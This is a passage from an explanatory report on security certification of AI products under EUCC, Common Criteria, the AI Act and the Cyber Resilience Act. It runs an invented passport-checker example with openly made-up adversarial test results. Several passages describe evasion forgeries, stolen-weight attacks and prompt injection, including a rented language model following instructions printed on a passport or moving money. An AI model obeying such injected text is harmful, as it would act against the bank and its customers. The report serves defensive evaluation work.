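Buyers often pay too little attention to which version of a product was certified. Under EUCC, the holder of a certificate promises that any product it sells with reference to the certificate is "strictly identical" to the certified one. To check this, the bank can ask for a cryptographic hash of the certified weights and compare it with the hash of the file it receives. The bank also needs to check that certificates for components match the product. Patel describes certificates for encryption algorithms that cover the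 right library but the wrong key size, or that the vendor earned on a different processor or before the latest patch.

A reassuring sentence about threats in the certification report can mean very little. Brown writes that the evaluation of MindSpore 1.9 revealed no threats that the evaluated functions fail to counter, but Huawei had listed only one threat.

The lack of any listed residual vulnerabilities is the hardest omission to interpret. The evaluators may have found none, or the certification body may have decided not to publish them. The bank should ask the developer and get the answer in writing. The developer may not have seen the full technical report, but it will usually know about weaknesses found in testing.

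### What an AI buyer still needs

Suppose the bank has followed all eight steps and found nothing wrong. It may still know only that some evaluators attacked the checker for six weeks and found no exploitable vulnerability. To judge whether its own forgers would do better, it needs to know:

- which classes of attack the testers tried, including those that failed
- what the attacker knew and could see
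- the budget for each attack in queries, working time and computing power
- the number of independent trials
- the success rate for each attack, with a confidence limit
- which model, settings and test data produced the results

A laboratory could fit all of this on one page. The example entry below is for the invented document checker, and its results are made up. It assumes that the developer claims resistance at VAN.3 and a success rate below 5 per cent for each attack method within that level.

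| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Document checker 4.2, with hashes for the weights and the software that runs them |
| Settings | Accepts scores above 0.95; shows only the verdict; five photographs a day |
| Test data | Private set F-7: 308 forgeries of 31 passport designs and 1,000 genuine passports, none seen by the developer; the laboratory publishes a hash of the set |
| Accuracy without attack | Accepted 934 of 1,000 genuine passports; true rate above 91.9%, with 95% confidence |
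| Test plan | The laboratory fixed the number of trials and the pass mark before it started |

| | Altered page | Forgery designed on the public base model | Forgery designed on stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Public information | The name of the base model, which is public | The checker's exact weights |
| Budget for each forgery | 20 photographs, two days' work | 20 photographs, two days' work, 10 hours on one graphics processor | 1 photograph, two weeks' work |
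| Forgeries tried | 124 | 124 | 60 |
| Accepted at least once | 1 (0.8%) | 2 (1.6%) | 30 (50%) |
| True rate, with 95% confidence | Below 3.8% | Below 5.0% | Below 61.3% |
| Attack score | 8, Basic | 11, Enhanced-Basic | 20, High |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Residual vulnerability |

The bank would learn more from this page than from a plain "pass". Forgeries designed on the public model succeeded in two of 124 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 5 per cent, so the checker only just met its limit. Anyone who steals the weights can get about half of their forgeries accepted. That attack is beyond the claimed level, so it doesn't affect the verdict, but the bank has good reason to ask who can read the weights file.

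The page should have a column or line for every method the laboratory tried. It would be misleading if the laboratory tried 20 methods and reported only the three that made the checker look best. A hash of the test data also helps, because it lets the laboratory show in a later dispute that it hasn't swapped the forgeries, without revealing anything about them.

### How much to disclose

The best argument for publishing such results is that outsiders can see what is missing. A specialist who reads the list of attacks may notice that the laboratory didn't try an obvious one, an omission the certification body could easily overlook. Banks could also compare two checkers if the laboratories used similar attacks and budgets, and a second laboratory could try to repeat the results.

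The same page could help a forger decide which method to try first. Publication can also lower an attack's score. If an attack scores 14, including 3 points for restricted knowledge of how the checker filters photographs, publishing the filter's design reduces the score to 11. A checker that had resisted every attack within reach at VAN.3 would then fail, because this attack would now be within reach.

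Developers also have trade secrets to protect, such as which base model they adapted and how much accuracy it lost when they hardened it. EUCC obliges laboratories, certification bodies and authorities to protect business secrets, so a laboratory isn't free to publish whatever it thinks buyers should know.

These objections are much stronger for some details than for others. A forger gains little from reading that testers altered printed pages and succeeded once in 124 attempts, but a lot from the recipe for the forgery that worked. The sensible default is to publish the attack classes, budgets, counts and rates, and to withhold the recipes, the test images and any design details that are not already public. A serious weakness that the developer can't fix quickly is a harder case, because secrecy protects existing customers but means that new ones buy the product without knowing about the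 weakness.

One compromise is for the certification body to publish the results page and give serious buyers the rest in a restricted annex, under a confidentiality agreement. This suits a large bank with its own security staff, but a small firm may lack the bargaining power to get the annex or the staff to understand it. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely.

Laboratories can also share results. If a developer builds on a product that already has an EUCC certificate and the new product undergoes a composite evaluation, the laboratory that evaluated the certified product must give the relevant information to the one evaluating the new product. Their certification bodies must do the same. Evaluators of the document checker could then learn which attacks almost worked on a certified base model, without the attacks becoming public. At present this is mostly hypothetical for AI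 products, because fine-tuning rules out the usual composite method.

Under EUCC rules, when a vulnerability is found after certification, the certification body tells the national authority about its impact, the changes the product needs, and whether other certified products may be affected, but not how to exploit it. Public reports on AI products could include and omit the same kinds of information.

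Certifiers can also publish the tests in advance. ND iTC, an international group that writes Common Criteria requirements for network devices, publishes the evaluators' tasks so that developers, evaluators and users know what the laboratory tests and how thoroughly. The laboratory must carry out these tasks for any product that claims conformance to the group's protection profile. For a trained model, certifiers could likewise publish the methods and the number of trials, as long as they kept the test images private.

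### System cards and outside tests

Developers of large language models often publish a system card with a new model. It describes the model's capabilities, the tests that the developer and sometimes outsiders ran, and the remaining risks. A card may well include success rates for prompt injection or jailbreaks, which makes it more informative on that point than many certification reports. But the developer chooses the tests, decides which results to publish and writes the conclusions. The developer can also report that an attack succeeded in 8 per cent of attempts even if nobody agreed beforehand what rate would be acceptable.

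Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter the product, and they can publish a great deal. The organisers of the 2026 verification competition, for example, published the programs' failures as well as their successes. These programs were research tools rather than products on sale, but a laboratory could report attacks on a product in the same detail. The organisers ranked the programs without setting a pass mark, so readers had to decide whether even the winner was good enough for their purposes.

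A bank can use either kind of publication to fill gaps in a certification report, after checking that the tests covered the same version and settings. If the checker runs on a rented language model, the provider's system card may be the only public evidence about that model. The bank could then choose the results that matter most, write them into the contract as limits, and have a laboratory test the product against them.

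## Does a certificate survive retraining, updates and new attacks?

Suppose version 4.2 of the document checker is certified, and six months later the company releases version 4.3, trained on newer passports. The certificate covers only 4.2. Under EUCC, the company can't cite the certificate when selling 4.3, because the two products aren't strictly identical.

According to Patel, this leaves customers with two choices when a developer releases a security patch. They can install it and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version along with a flaw that attackers now know about. Schemes have procedures for extending a certificate to an updated product, but he thinks these procedures are slower than attackers. Trained models make the problem worse, because developers may update them often and many of the updates don't change the program code.

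### Changes that leave the code alone

| Change | What is different afterwards | How it could weaken the document checker |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All the weights | The model forgets a type of forgery, or learns from planted images |
| Fine-tuning by the bank | Some or all of the weights | The model adapts to honest applicants and becomes less suspicious |
| Compression (storing the weights less precisely, or removing some) | The numbers the model calculates with | A forgery that scored 0.94 now scores 0.96 and passes |
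| New system instructions | The developer's text | The agent loses a rule about when to refer a passport |
| New retrieval data | The reference file of passport designs | The file includes a false design |
| New tools | What the agent can do | A successful prompt injection can now move money |
| A supplier's unannounced model change | The rented model, on the supplier's servers | Any of the above, without the company knowing |

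Of the changes in this table, only adding a tool normally requires new code, and an administrator may be able to do that in the settings instead. A version number that tracks only the code would therefore miss most of these changes. The company needs a hash of the weights, the instructions and the reference file, plus a list of the tools and their permissions. It can't hash a rented model, so it has to rely on the supplier to keep a dated version unchanged.

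Training alone can change a model's robustness a lot. When Huawei hardened ResNet50 with MindSpore, the network became much better at classifying photographs altered to fool it and worse at classifying ordinary ones. Later retraining on ordinary photographs could plausibly reverse some of both effects. A developer who checked only accuracy on ordinary photographs would then see an improvement and release a model that was more vulnerable to attack.

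The closest evidence on compression comes from the networks that Szász and colleagues built to react to rounding differences between computers. Compression usually changes a model's calculations much more than rounding does, so a laboratory that attacked the full-size model shouldn't assume its results hold for a compressed copy.

### How a certificate carries over to a new version

Assurance continuity is the set of procedures for keeping a certificate useful after something changes. The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) sets the international minimum, and its *Assurance Continuity* (2021) describes three procedures.

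| Procedure | When it applies | Who does most of the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | A minor change | The developer | The existing certificate also covers the new version |
| Re-evaluation | A major change | The laboratory, reusing earlier results that still apply | A new certificate |
| Re-assessment | The product is the same but attacks have improved | The laboratory, which repeats the vulnerability analysis | The certificate's validity may change |

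National schemes build on these rules. Sweden's follows a newer edition from February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

A developer who wants the certificate maintained writes an impact analysis listing every change since the certified version. The developer checks whether each change affects the evidence from the original evaluation, including the security target, design documents, user guidance, tests and vulnerability analysis. The developer then updates the affected documents and states how each change affects the assurance. The certification body reviews this reasoning and decides whether the changes are minor or major.

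The European Commission added definitions of "minor" and "major" changes to EUCC in December 2025. A minor change "does not adversely impact" the assurance expressed in the certificate, while a major change may. Corrections to the wording of a document are minor. Changes that fix an exploitable vulnerability are major, and so are several minor changes that together have a significant effect on security.

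The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on assurance. According to CCDB, a change that affects many parts of a product may have no effect, while one that affects a very small part may have far-reaching effects. For example, lowering the checker's acceptance score changes only one number but invalidates the laboratory's results.

Whether retraining counts as a major change should depend on what the certificate claims. If the security target limits how many forgeries the checker accepts, the laboratory's results apply to the old weights, and calling the change major seems the only reasonable choice. If the security target covers only the login screen and the encrypted image store, the company could fairly call the same retraining minor. A narrow certificate is therefore much easier to maintain, which gives developers another reason to leave the model out of the security target.

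Certifiers have written worked examples to make these decisions more consistent. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017) covers smart cards, and ENISA's *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) covers certified products more generally and emphasizes vulnerability analysis. Evaluators of AI products would benefit from similar examples for weights, system instructions and retrieval data.

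### Patches under EUCC

A developer can have its patching process evaluated along with the product. The laboratory checks that the update mechanism works as claimed and that the parts open to patching are separate enough not to affect the security of the rest of the product. The European Commission then lets the developer release three kinds of patch without waiting for a full review.

| What the patch does | What the developer must do within five working days |
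|---|---|
| Changes only functions outside the target of evaluation | Report it to the certification body; the certificate stays the same |
| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Send it to the laboratory for review |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Send it to the laboratory for re-evaluation, which can run while customers install the patch |

A major change that fixes a less serious vulnerability requires an ordinary review of the certificate. None of these rules mentions trained weights, so the certification body would have to decide how they apply to three changes to the document checker.

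The first is routine retraining. If criminals have found a forgery that almost always works, the company can probably treat a retrained model as a critical fix and release it at once. Monthly retraining to improve accuracy is harder to classify. The company could ask the certification body to agree in advance that it is a minor change, but a change is minor only if it doesn't reduce assurance, and nobody knows whether the new weights resist forgeries until somebody has attacked them. The certification body should refuse unless every new model has to pass a test before release.

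New retrieval data is better suited to advance agreement. Countries occasionally redesign their passports, and the bank can't wait months for a re-evaluation before it accepts a new design. The company could require a fixed file format, have two employees approve each entry, and make the checker reject files without a valid digital signature. The laboratory would test those controls once. The controls would stop an outsider from adding a false design, but two careless or bribed employees could still approve one.

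The third change is a supplier's update to a rented model outside the boundary. CCDB suggests that a change to software outside the boundary is likely to be minor if its interface stays the same. That works for a database, but a language model with an unchanged interface can start following instructions printed on a passport. EUCC's definition of a major change fits this case better because it includes changes in the product's environment that may reduce assurance. The company still can't analyse a change it hasn't heard about, so its contract with the supplier should require advance notice and a fixed version. It can also send the model the same private test questions every day and investigate if the answers change.

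Compressed versions may fall under a different rule. Since the December 2025 amendment, a certification body can certify a product series, meaning products with the same functional basis that meet the same security needs but differ in design, hardware or software. The company could propose the full-size checker and two compressed versions for phones as one series. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* lists separate guidelines for evaluating a series. The laboratory should still attack each version, for the reasons above.

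### Validity, review and suspension

An EUCC certificate lasts for up to five years, or longer if the national authority approves. The certification body can choose a shorter period to suit the product. Five years is also the international default, but *Certificate Validity* (2021), from the CCRA's management committee, explains that this period is administrative. It determines how long a product stays on the public list and doesn't indicate whether the product can resist attack. One or two years would probably be more sensible for a certificate that includes a model's error rate.

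A certificate's holder can request a review when the certificate has less than nine months left, when something has changed, or when the holder wants the vulnerability assessment repeated against current attacks. The certification body can also start a review itself. After the review, it can confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with one that has a later expiry date or a different scope. Japan's scheme, run by the government agency IPA, also allows extensions. IPA normally extends a certificate for five years from the date of a successful re-assessment, if the applicant agrees to publish the report. It doesn't limit the number of applications.

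Suspension gives the holder time to fix a problem. The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend this to a year in total. The certificate remains formally valid, but the holder must stop advertising the product as certified and tell purchasers why the certificate was suspended, leaving out details that would create a security risk. A bank should therefore check a certificate's expiry date and also its status on ENISA's website.

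### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current customer simply goes on using it. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

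When a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial under the Act if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. If the document checker counted as high-risk, the company might specify monthly retraining on passports that bank staff have verified, with the same architecture and a rule that no new model goes live if it accepts more than 5 per cent of test forgeries. Adding driving licences would fall outside that plan and change the intended purpose.

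The allowance is sensible, but its value depends on how specifically the provider describes the changes. A description such as "The model will be retrained to improve performance" would cover almost anything. Customers can also take on the provider's legal duties if they substantially modify a high-risk system. A bank might do this by fine-tuning the checker on its own applicants.

If a company's retraining plan satisfies the AI Act, the company can retrain as planned without a new assessment under the Act. But the plan doesn't keep an EUCC certificate valid for the new weights, because the retrained product differs from the certified one.

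### Four ways to keep up

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | Known weaknesses stay, and accuracy falls as passports change | New attacks on the frozen model |
| Certify the update process | Examining the data checks, training records and release rules, then auditing them | A bad model that a good process happens to produce |
| Re-run an agreed test suite on each release | Testers' time, and delays to good releases | Attacks that aren't in the suite |
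| Test at set intervals | A fresh search for weaknesses each time | Weak versions released between tests |

Freezing fits the existing rules best, and MindSpore's developer came close to it by assuming that customers don't retrain during inference. For freezing to work, customers must be able to tell that nothing has changed. Patel recommends a command that reports whether a product is in its certified configuration. For the checker, that command could compare the hashes of the weights and instructions with the certified ones.

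Patel mentions two options. A certifier could certify the process that produces new versions and test a sample of them, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. He warns that each option gives up part of what a certificate now means, and that no scheme has a workable version of either. The stable core looks promising for an agent, because the code that prevents it from opening an account without staff approval could stay the same for years while the company retrains the model every month.

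Re-running a test suite gives the most direct evidence about each release, but it can take a lot of work. If every forgery takes two days to make, a test with 124 new forgeries takes 248 working days. Twelve releases a year would keep more than a dozen testers busy full time on one attack method. Reusing the forgeries takes far less work but has the weaknesses of any fixed test set.

Repeated testing also blocks good releases by chance. A checker whose true rate of accepting forgeries is 1 per cent has a 13 per cent chance of failing the 124-forgery test, which allows two acceptances. Over twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one such failure is 81 per cent. The company will want to test again after a failure, so the rules have to set in advance how many more forgeries a second test needs.

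Some private schemes test at set intervals, which allows evaluators to look for new attacks instead of repeating old ones. If they test once a year and the company retrains monthly, eleven of that year's twelve models could reach customers untested.

The checker would probably do best to combine a frozen core, a modest private test suite for each release, and a full attack by specialists once a year or after any change of base model. The certificate would then need to name the release rule and the date of the last full attack, so the bank could tell how old the evidence was.

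### New attacks on an unchanged product

Maintenance doesn't help when new attacks emerge against an unchanged product. CCDB states that the procedure gives no assurance about attacks discovered since certification.

Under EUCC, the certificate holder has the main duty to watch for new attacks. It must monitor vulnerability information about the product and its known dependencies, and publish a way for outsiders to report problems. The certification body must monitor the products it has certified, partly through complaints and vulnerability reports. National authorities also check at least 4 per cent of certificates each year, chosen by risk. If they picked 4 per cent at random, a certificate would have about an 18 per cent chance of being checked in five years, so buyers depend heavily on the holder's honesty and skill.

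Suppose the checker holds a certificate at VAN.3, and the laboratory recorded the expert forger's 23-point attack as a residual vulnerability. Someone then publishes a program that automates the attack. The attack's score drops to 11, which is low enough to fail the product.

The company must record the problem, analyse its impact and, if applicable, recalculate the score. If the attack probably affects the product's conformity, the company must report this to the certification body or the national authority without undue delay. If other certified products build on the checker, the holders of those products' certificates must also be told about the potential vulnerability. National authorities then share what they learn with one another and with ENISA.

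If the company can fix the flaw, it proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. If it can't, and the flaw is no longer residual, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. Engineers can usually tell whether they have fixed a bug in ordinary software, but retraining an AI model may only reduce an attack's success rate, for example from 40 per cent to 4. It is then clear whether the flaw counts as fixed only if the security target sets a limit on that rate.

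Under the disclosure rule, a holder whose certificate is withdrawn must register any vulnerability that is both publicly known and remedied. As worded, this doesn't cover a flaw that nobody can fix, even though such a flaw is a reason for withdrawal and existing customers most need to know about it.

Attackers can also improve without anyone reporting a particular flaw. The holder can then request a re-assessment, in which the same laboratory looks for new attacks and rescores the old ones. Under CCDB's rules, the laboratory uses the original security target, so it can't add threats. If the holder never listed poisoning as a threat, a new poisoning method won't affect the result.

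The international rules are lenient when a product fails re-assessment. If the sponsor agrees to publish the report, the certificate keeps its original expiry date, and the public learns the lower level of resistance the product reached. If the sponsor refuses, the certificate moves to the archive. Under EUCC, the certification body must withdraw the certificate after a failed re-assessment, although it may issue a new one with a different scope.

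EUCC's rule is better for buyers, because few will notice a lower level in a separate report. For a trained model, the certification body should withdraw the certificate once an attack within the claimed level succeeds more often than the security target allows, unless the holder can bring the rate back within that limit during a suspension. The holder must keep a specimen of the certified product for at least five years after withdrawal. For an AI product, that specimen should include the exact weights, so a laboratory can check which earlier customers were exposed to the same attack.

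## Which schemes can certify an AI product, and what legal weight do they carry?

The company behind the document checker could take it to a Common Criteria laboratory, a firm of auditors or a private certifier. Each would examine something different, and a pass from most of them would have no special legal effect. The table also includes a standard without a settled assessment method, and the assessment that the EU's AI Act requires some products to undergo by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated for the purpose.

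| Scheme | What it examines | Who examines it | Output | AI-specific content | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Common Criteria schemes | One version of a product | Laboratory and certification body | Certificate and public report | Whatever the security target adds | Running outside the EU; replaced by EUCC inside it |
| EUCC | One version of a product, or a series | Laboratory and certification body | Certificate at "substantial" or "high" | No AI profile or guidance on its official lists | Issuing certificates |
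| CSPN, BSZ and LINCE | One version of a product, in a fixed time | Laboratory and national agency | Certificate | No AI category among BSZ's published scopes | Running |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | How organisations design, build, run and retire an AI system | Not settled | None of its own | 13 principles | Adopted; assessment method still in development in January 2026 |
| AIC4 | A cloud AI service and its controls | Auditor | Attestation report | A catalogue of criteria for AI services | Voluntary |
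| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Auditor and testers | Private certificate | Attacks on agents and failures by them | Voluntary |
| TÜV AUSTRIA | A machine-learning application | TÜV AUSTRIA | Private certificate | An audit catalogue for machine learning | Voluntary |
| AI Act assessment | A high-risk AI system and its provider's quality management | Notified body | Certificate with legal effect | The Act's requirements | Duties start in December 2027 |

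### Common Criteria certificates across borders

A Common Criteria certificate helps a seller abroad only if the authorities there accept it. Under the international recognition arrangement, certificates are normally recognized only up to EAL2, the limit that applied to MindSpore. The limit rises to EAL4 if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which is written by an international group under the arrangement's rules. No such profile covers AI products in general, so a developer who pays for an EAL4 certificate may find that a foreign ministry recognizes it only up to EAL2. The ministry can still read the public documents and decide to rely on the full EAL4 evaluation.

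In the EU, EUCC has replaced the national schemes it covers, which lost their effect in February 2025 under the European Commission's regulation. Evaluations already under way had until February 2026 to finish. Older certificates stay valid until they expire, including the two that MindSpore received from the Dutch scheme. If a review of either one led to a new certificate, the replacement would have to be an EUCC certificate.

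EUCC doesn't let developers assess their own products. It has only two assurance levels, "substantial" (VAN.1 and VAN.2) and "high" (VAN.3 to VAN.5). MindSpore 1.9's result at EAL4 would count as "high" under EUCC, even though its pass marks were easy to meet.

The European Commission's public web page *EU cybersecurity certification framework* explains that "high" means a product passed the highest security tests. This can mislead readers, because a product certified as "high" at VAN.3 has not undergone the harder tests of VAN.4 and VAN.5. Buyers should check the EUCC mark itself, which must show the VAN level as well as the word "high".

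EUCC reserves VAN.4 and VAN.5 for two established fields (smart cards and hardware devices with security boxes) and for products that follow certain listed protection profiles. An AI developer whose product falls outside these groups has to persuade the national authority that the case is exceptional and get its approval for the evaluation method. The lists that the European Commission revised in December 2025 include three profiles for passport chips, but none for software that checks photographs of passports.

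A developer can still apply for an EUCC certificate for any ICT product at the lower VAN levels, using a security target it wrote itself. The missing profile therefore makes AI certificates hard to compare, but it doesn't prevent certification. The modular profile proposed in the ICCC abstract might eventually fill the gap.

All EU countries recognise an EUCC certificate. A certificate from the United States or Japan doesn't get the same recognition unless that country's government concludes an agreement with the EU. The government must have deterrent penalties and an independent public authority with powers to investigate. For certificates at the "high" level, it must also accept joint checks equivalent to the peer assessments that EU certification bodies undergo at least every five years.

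### Evaluations with a fixed time limit

A full Common Criteria evaluation is too slow and expensive for many products. ANSSI and BSI (2022) explain that France introduced a quicker certificate, the CSPN, to reduce developers' preparation and concentrate testing on the parts that contribute most to the security claims. Germany followed with the BSZ in 2021. Spain's LINCE and the Netherlands' BSPA are similar schemes.

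Experts from these schemes helped to write a common method, EN 17640. According to CEN-CENELEC (2022), it is compatible with all four and can support evaluations at each of the EU's assurance levels, including "basic", which EUCC doesn't offer. The Estonian standards catalogue's entry for EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026) shows no directive or regulation linked to the amended edition, which is valid from 15 July 2026. EN 17640 is therefore a method that a scheme can adopt, and following it has no legal effect by itself.

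Countries that share the method don't always recognise each other's certificates. jtsec, a Spanish laboratory, describes vendors who had to pass both CSPN and LINCE to sell in France and Spain, although the two schemes were quite similar. France and Germany have recognised each other's certificates since June 2022, and ANSSI reports that they have renewed the agreement on the basis of EN 17640.

The document checker would have trouble qualifying for the German scheme. BSI's *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung (BSZ)* offers certification for network components, internet-connected embedded devices, and connectors to Germany's health network. The products in BSI's *Current certificates according to fixed-time cybersecurity certification (BSZ)* in 2025 included gateways, adapters and access points. BSI may have widened the scheme since then. ICCC's *BSI Scheme for Fixed-Time Certification*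 (2026), a talk on the scheme's latest developments, was scheduled for 30 September in Rome.

A time limit also weakens any claim about an error rate. Suppose an evaluation gave testers 25 working days to attack the checker, and each forgery took two days. They could make 12. Even if the checker rejected all of them, the testers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 22 per cent of such forgeries succeed. Fixed-time testing works better for conventional flaws, because a single successful break-in proves the flaw exists.

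### ETSI's baseline for AI systems

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a security standard written specifically for AI by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. It applies to deep neural networks, including generative AI, but not to systems that academics build only for research. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. They include evaluating threats, tracking assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data, models and prompts, and monitoring behaviour in use.

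National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Even if widely adopted, it is not a certification scheme. One of its principles is to "conduct appropriate testing and evaluation", which an assessor could check by asking whether the company tests its model or whether the model resists attack. A companion specification, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess a system against the standard, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development.

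ETSI describes the standard as positioned to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, but that does not make it a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request and referenced in the EU's Official Journal. The Estonian catalogue lists no linked directive or regulation for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A developer who follows all 13 of the standard's principles can therefore still have to prove compliance with the AI Act separately.

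ETSI's specification TS 104 008, announced in January (ETSI, 2026), describes automated, continuous assessment for products that keep changing, to replace audits at a single point in time. It could help the checker's developer monitor monthly retraining, but it doesn't extend an EUCC certificate to the retrained weights.

### An auditor's attestation for cloud AI

In 2021 BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI services that run in the cloud. AIC4 covers subjects such as robustness, data quality and explainability, and it supplements C5, BSI's existing catalogue of general cloud security controls.

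The examiner is an auditor of the kind that checks company accounts. The provider describes its service and its controls, and the auditor gathers evidence and issues an attestation report with an opinion on whether those controls meet the criteria. The opinion can cover only the design of the controls on one date, or also how they worked over several months. BSI wrote the criteria but doesn't review the auditor's work or issue a certificate, so no one has the role that the certification body has in the Common Criteria.

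For example, Huawei Cloud's text-recognition service, which turns images of text into editable text, passed an AIC4 evaluation in December 2021, according to MindSpore's announcement. MindSpore calls this a "certification", which blurs the difference between an evaluation and a certification.

It also gives two figures, both the company's own. A model that finds the boxes of text in an image was only 66 per cent accurate under three kinds of attack. Huawei's team then developed defences that identify altered images with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The second figure measures how well the defences detect altered images, not how well the model finds text in them, so the two figures don't show an improvement from 66 to 95 per cent.

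Even the higher figure is hard to use without knowing how many alarms are false. If one image in 1,000 is an attack and the detector misclassifies about 5 per cent of both attacks and other images, about 98 per cent of its alarms will be false. The announcement doesn't give the number of test images or the attack settings, and it doesn't attribute either figure to the auditor.

An attestation can still be useful to a bank that rents a service. An auditor who follows the controls for several months may notice that staff skipped a robustness test before a release, which a laboratory testing one frozen version would never see. But the auditor assesses whether the provider's controls work, which doesn't establish that the model itself works against a forger.

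### Private certificates

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, developed its audit catalogue with machine-learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University in Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the catalogue, which covers secure software development, performance, data quality, data protection and ethics. The first version applied only to low-risk products trained on labelled examples. The document checker is trained on labelled examples, but a bank that opens accounts automatically might not consider it low-risk.

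AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also arranges insurance for such agents. Its requirements cover risks such as data leaks, prompt injection and unauthorised tool calls, so they suit the agent version of the checker much better than the Common Criteria catalogue does. An insurer loses money if a certified agent causes expensive damage, so unlike the usual sponsor, it has a reason to want hard tests. But it also wants to sell policies, which gives it a reason to avoid a standard that few customers could meet.

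A private certificate gets its force from contracts. A bank can refuse to buy an AI product without one, and an insurer can make one a condition of cover. A developer who lies about holding one may face a claim for misrepresentation. No EU authority has to treat a product as compliant because it has a private certificate.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main security duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and the document checker is probably not one of them. The high-risk list includes several kinds of biometric system, but not software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be. The entry on border control excludes travel document verification, and the entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection. But a system that picks wanted people out of an airport crowd would be high-risk.

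*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment delayed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The Act sets no maximum success rate for any of these attacks. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, so buyers will at least have a claim to examine.

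Article 43 determines who checks.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most of the listed uses, such as software that ranks job applicants | The provider |
| Listed biometric uses, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Listed biometric uses in all other cases | A notified body |
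| AI in a product with its own EU safety law | Whoever that law requires, which may be a notified body |

For most listed uses, then, no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. A notified body that does assess a biometric system gets full access to the training, validation and test data, and runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. A security tester would want the trained model and its parameters at the start, but the notified body can demand them only when every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient.

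If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years. This is the closest EU law comes to a compulsory certificate for an AI product. It covers all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight, not just resistance to attack.

A voluntary certificate can contribute through Article 42. A high-risk system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat it as compliant unless they have good evidence that it isn't. There are three limits:

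- The scheme must come under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and its references must be in the Official Journal. EUCC comes under that Act. CSPN, BSZ, AIC4 and the private schemes don't.
- The presumption applies only to the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, not to accuracy or to robustness against ordinary errors.
- It extends only as far as the certificate does.

The last of these matters most. Suppose the maker of the airport system gets an EUCC certificate for its login screen and encrypted database. The presumption would cover those functions at most, and the maker would still have to show that nobody can poison the training data or escape recognition with patterned glasses. To get the full benefit, the maker would need a security target that includes threats and requirements for each attack named in Article 15 that applies to the system. Even then, the certificate wouldn't replace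 assessment by a notified body where Article 43 requires it.

### How the draft standard could reduce outside checks

CEN and CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, would add some technical detail to Article 15. The ICCC abstract for a talk on 1 October 2026 still used the draft name. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guide to conformity assessment for use until harmonised standards are ready.

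Once the standard is final and its reference is published in the Official Journal, providers who follow it will get a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, without needing a certificate. If harmonised standards also cover the Act's other requirements, providers of biometric systems will be able to assess their own systems. Completing the standards could therefore reduce the number of compulsory outside assessments, and those that remain should be more consistent because notified bodies will work from a common text.

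Manufacturers probably see this as the main attraction of standards. It makes the standard's pass marks very important to a buyer, because in many cases only the provider will apply them before the product is sold.

### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The document checker isn't high-risk AI, but that doesn't exempt it from EU security law. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must handle flaws and supply security updates.

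Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but the rules are stricter for products that the Act lists as "important", which include identity management systems, operating systems and firewalls. Manufacturers can assess the lower class of important products themselves only if they apply harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable EU certification scheme. Firewalls and other products in the higher class always need an outside assessment or an EU certificate. The checker's developer would have to work out whether judging passports makes the checker an identity management system, which is arguable.

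Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) are further along than those for AI security. ETSI began the approval process for 17 CRA standards in August 2026, according to *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026). Vendors can prove compliance in other ways, although the article describes the standards as ones they will have to meet. For many important products, using another way means bringing in an outside body.

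Some products will come under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. Issuing security updates promptly is therefore not enough if the manufacturer ignores evasion attacks.

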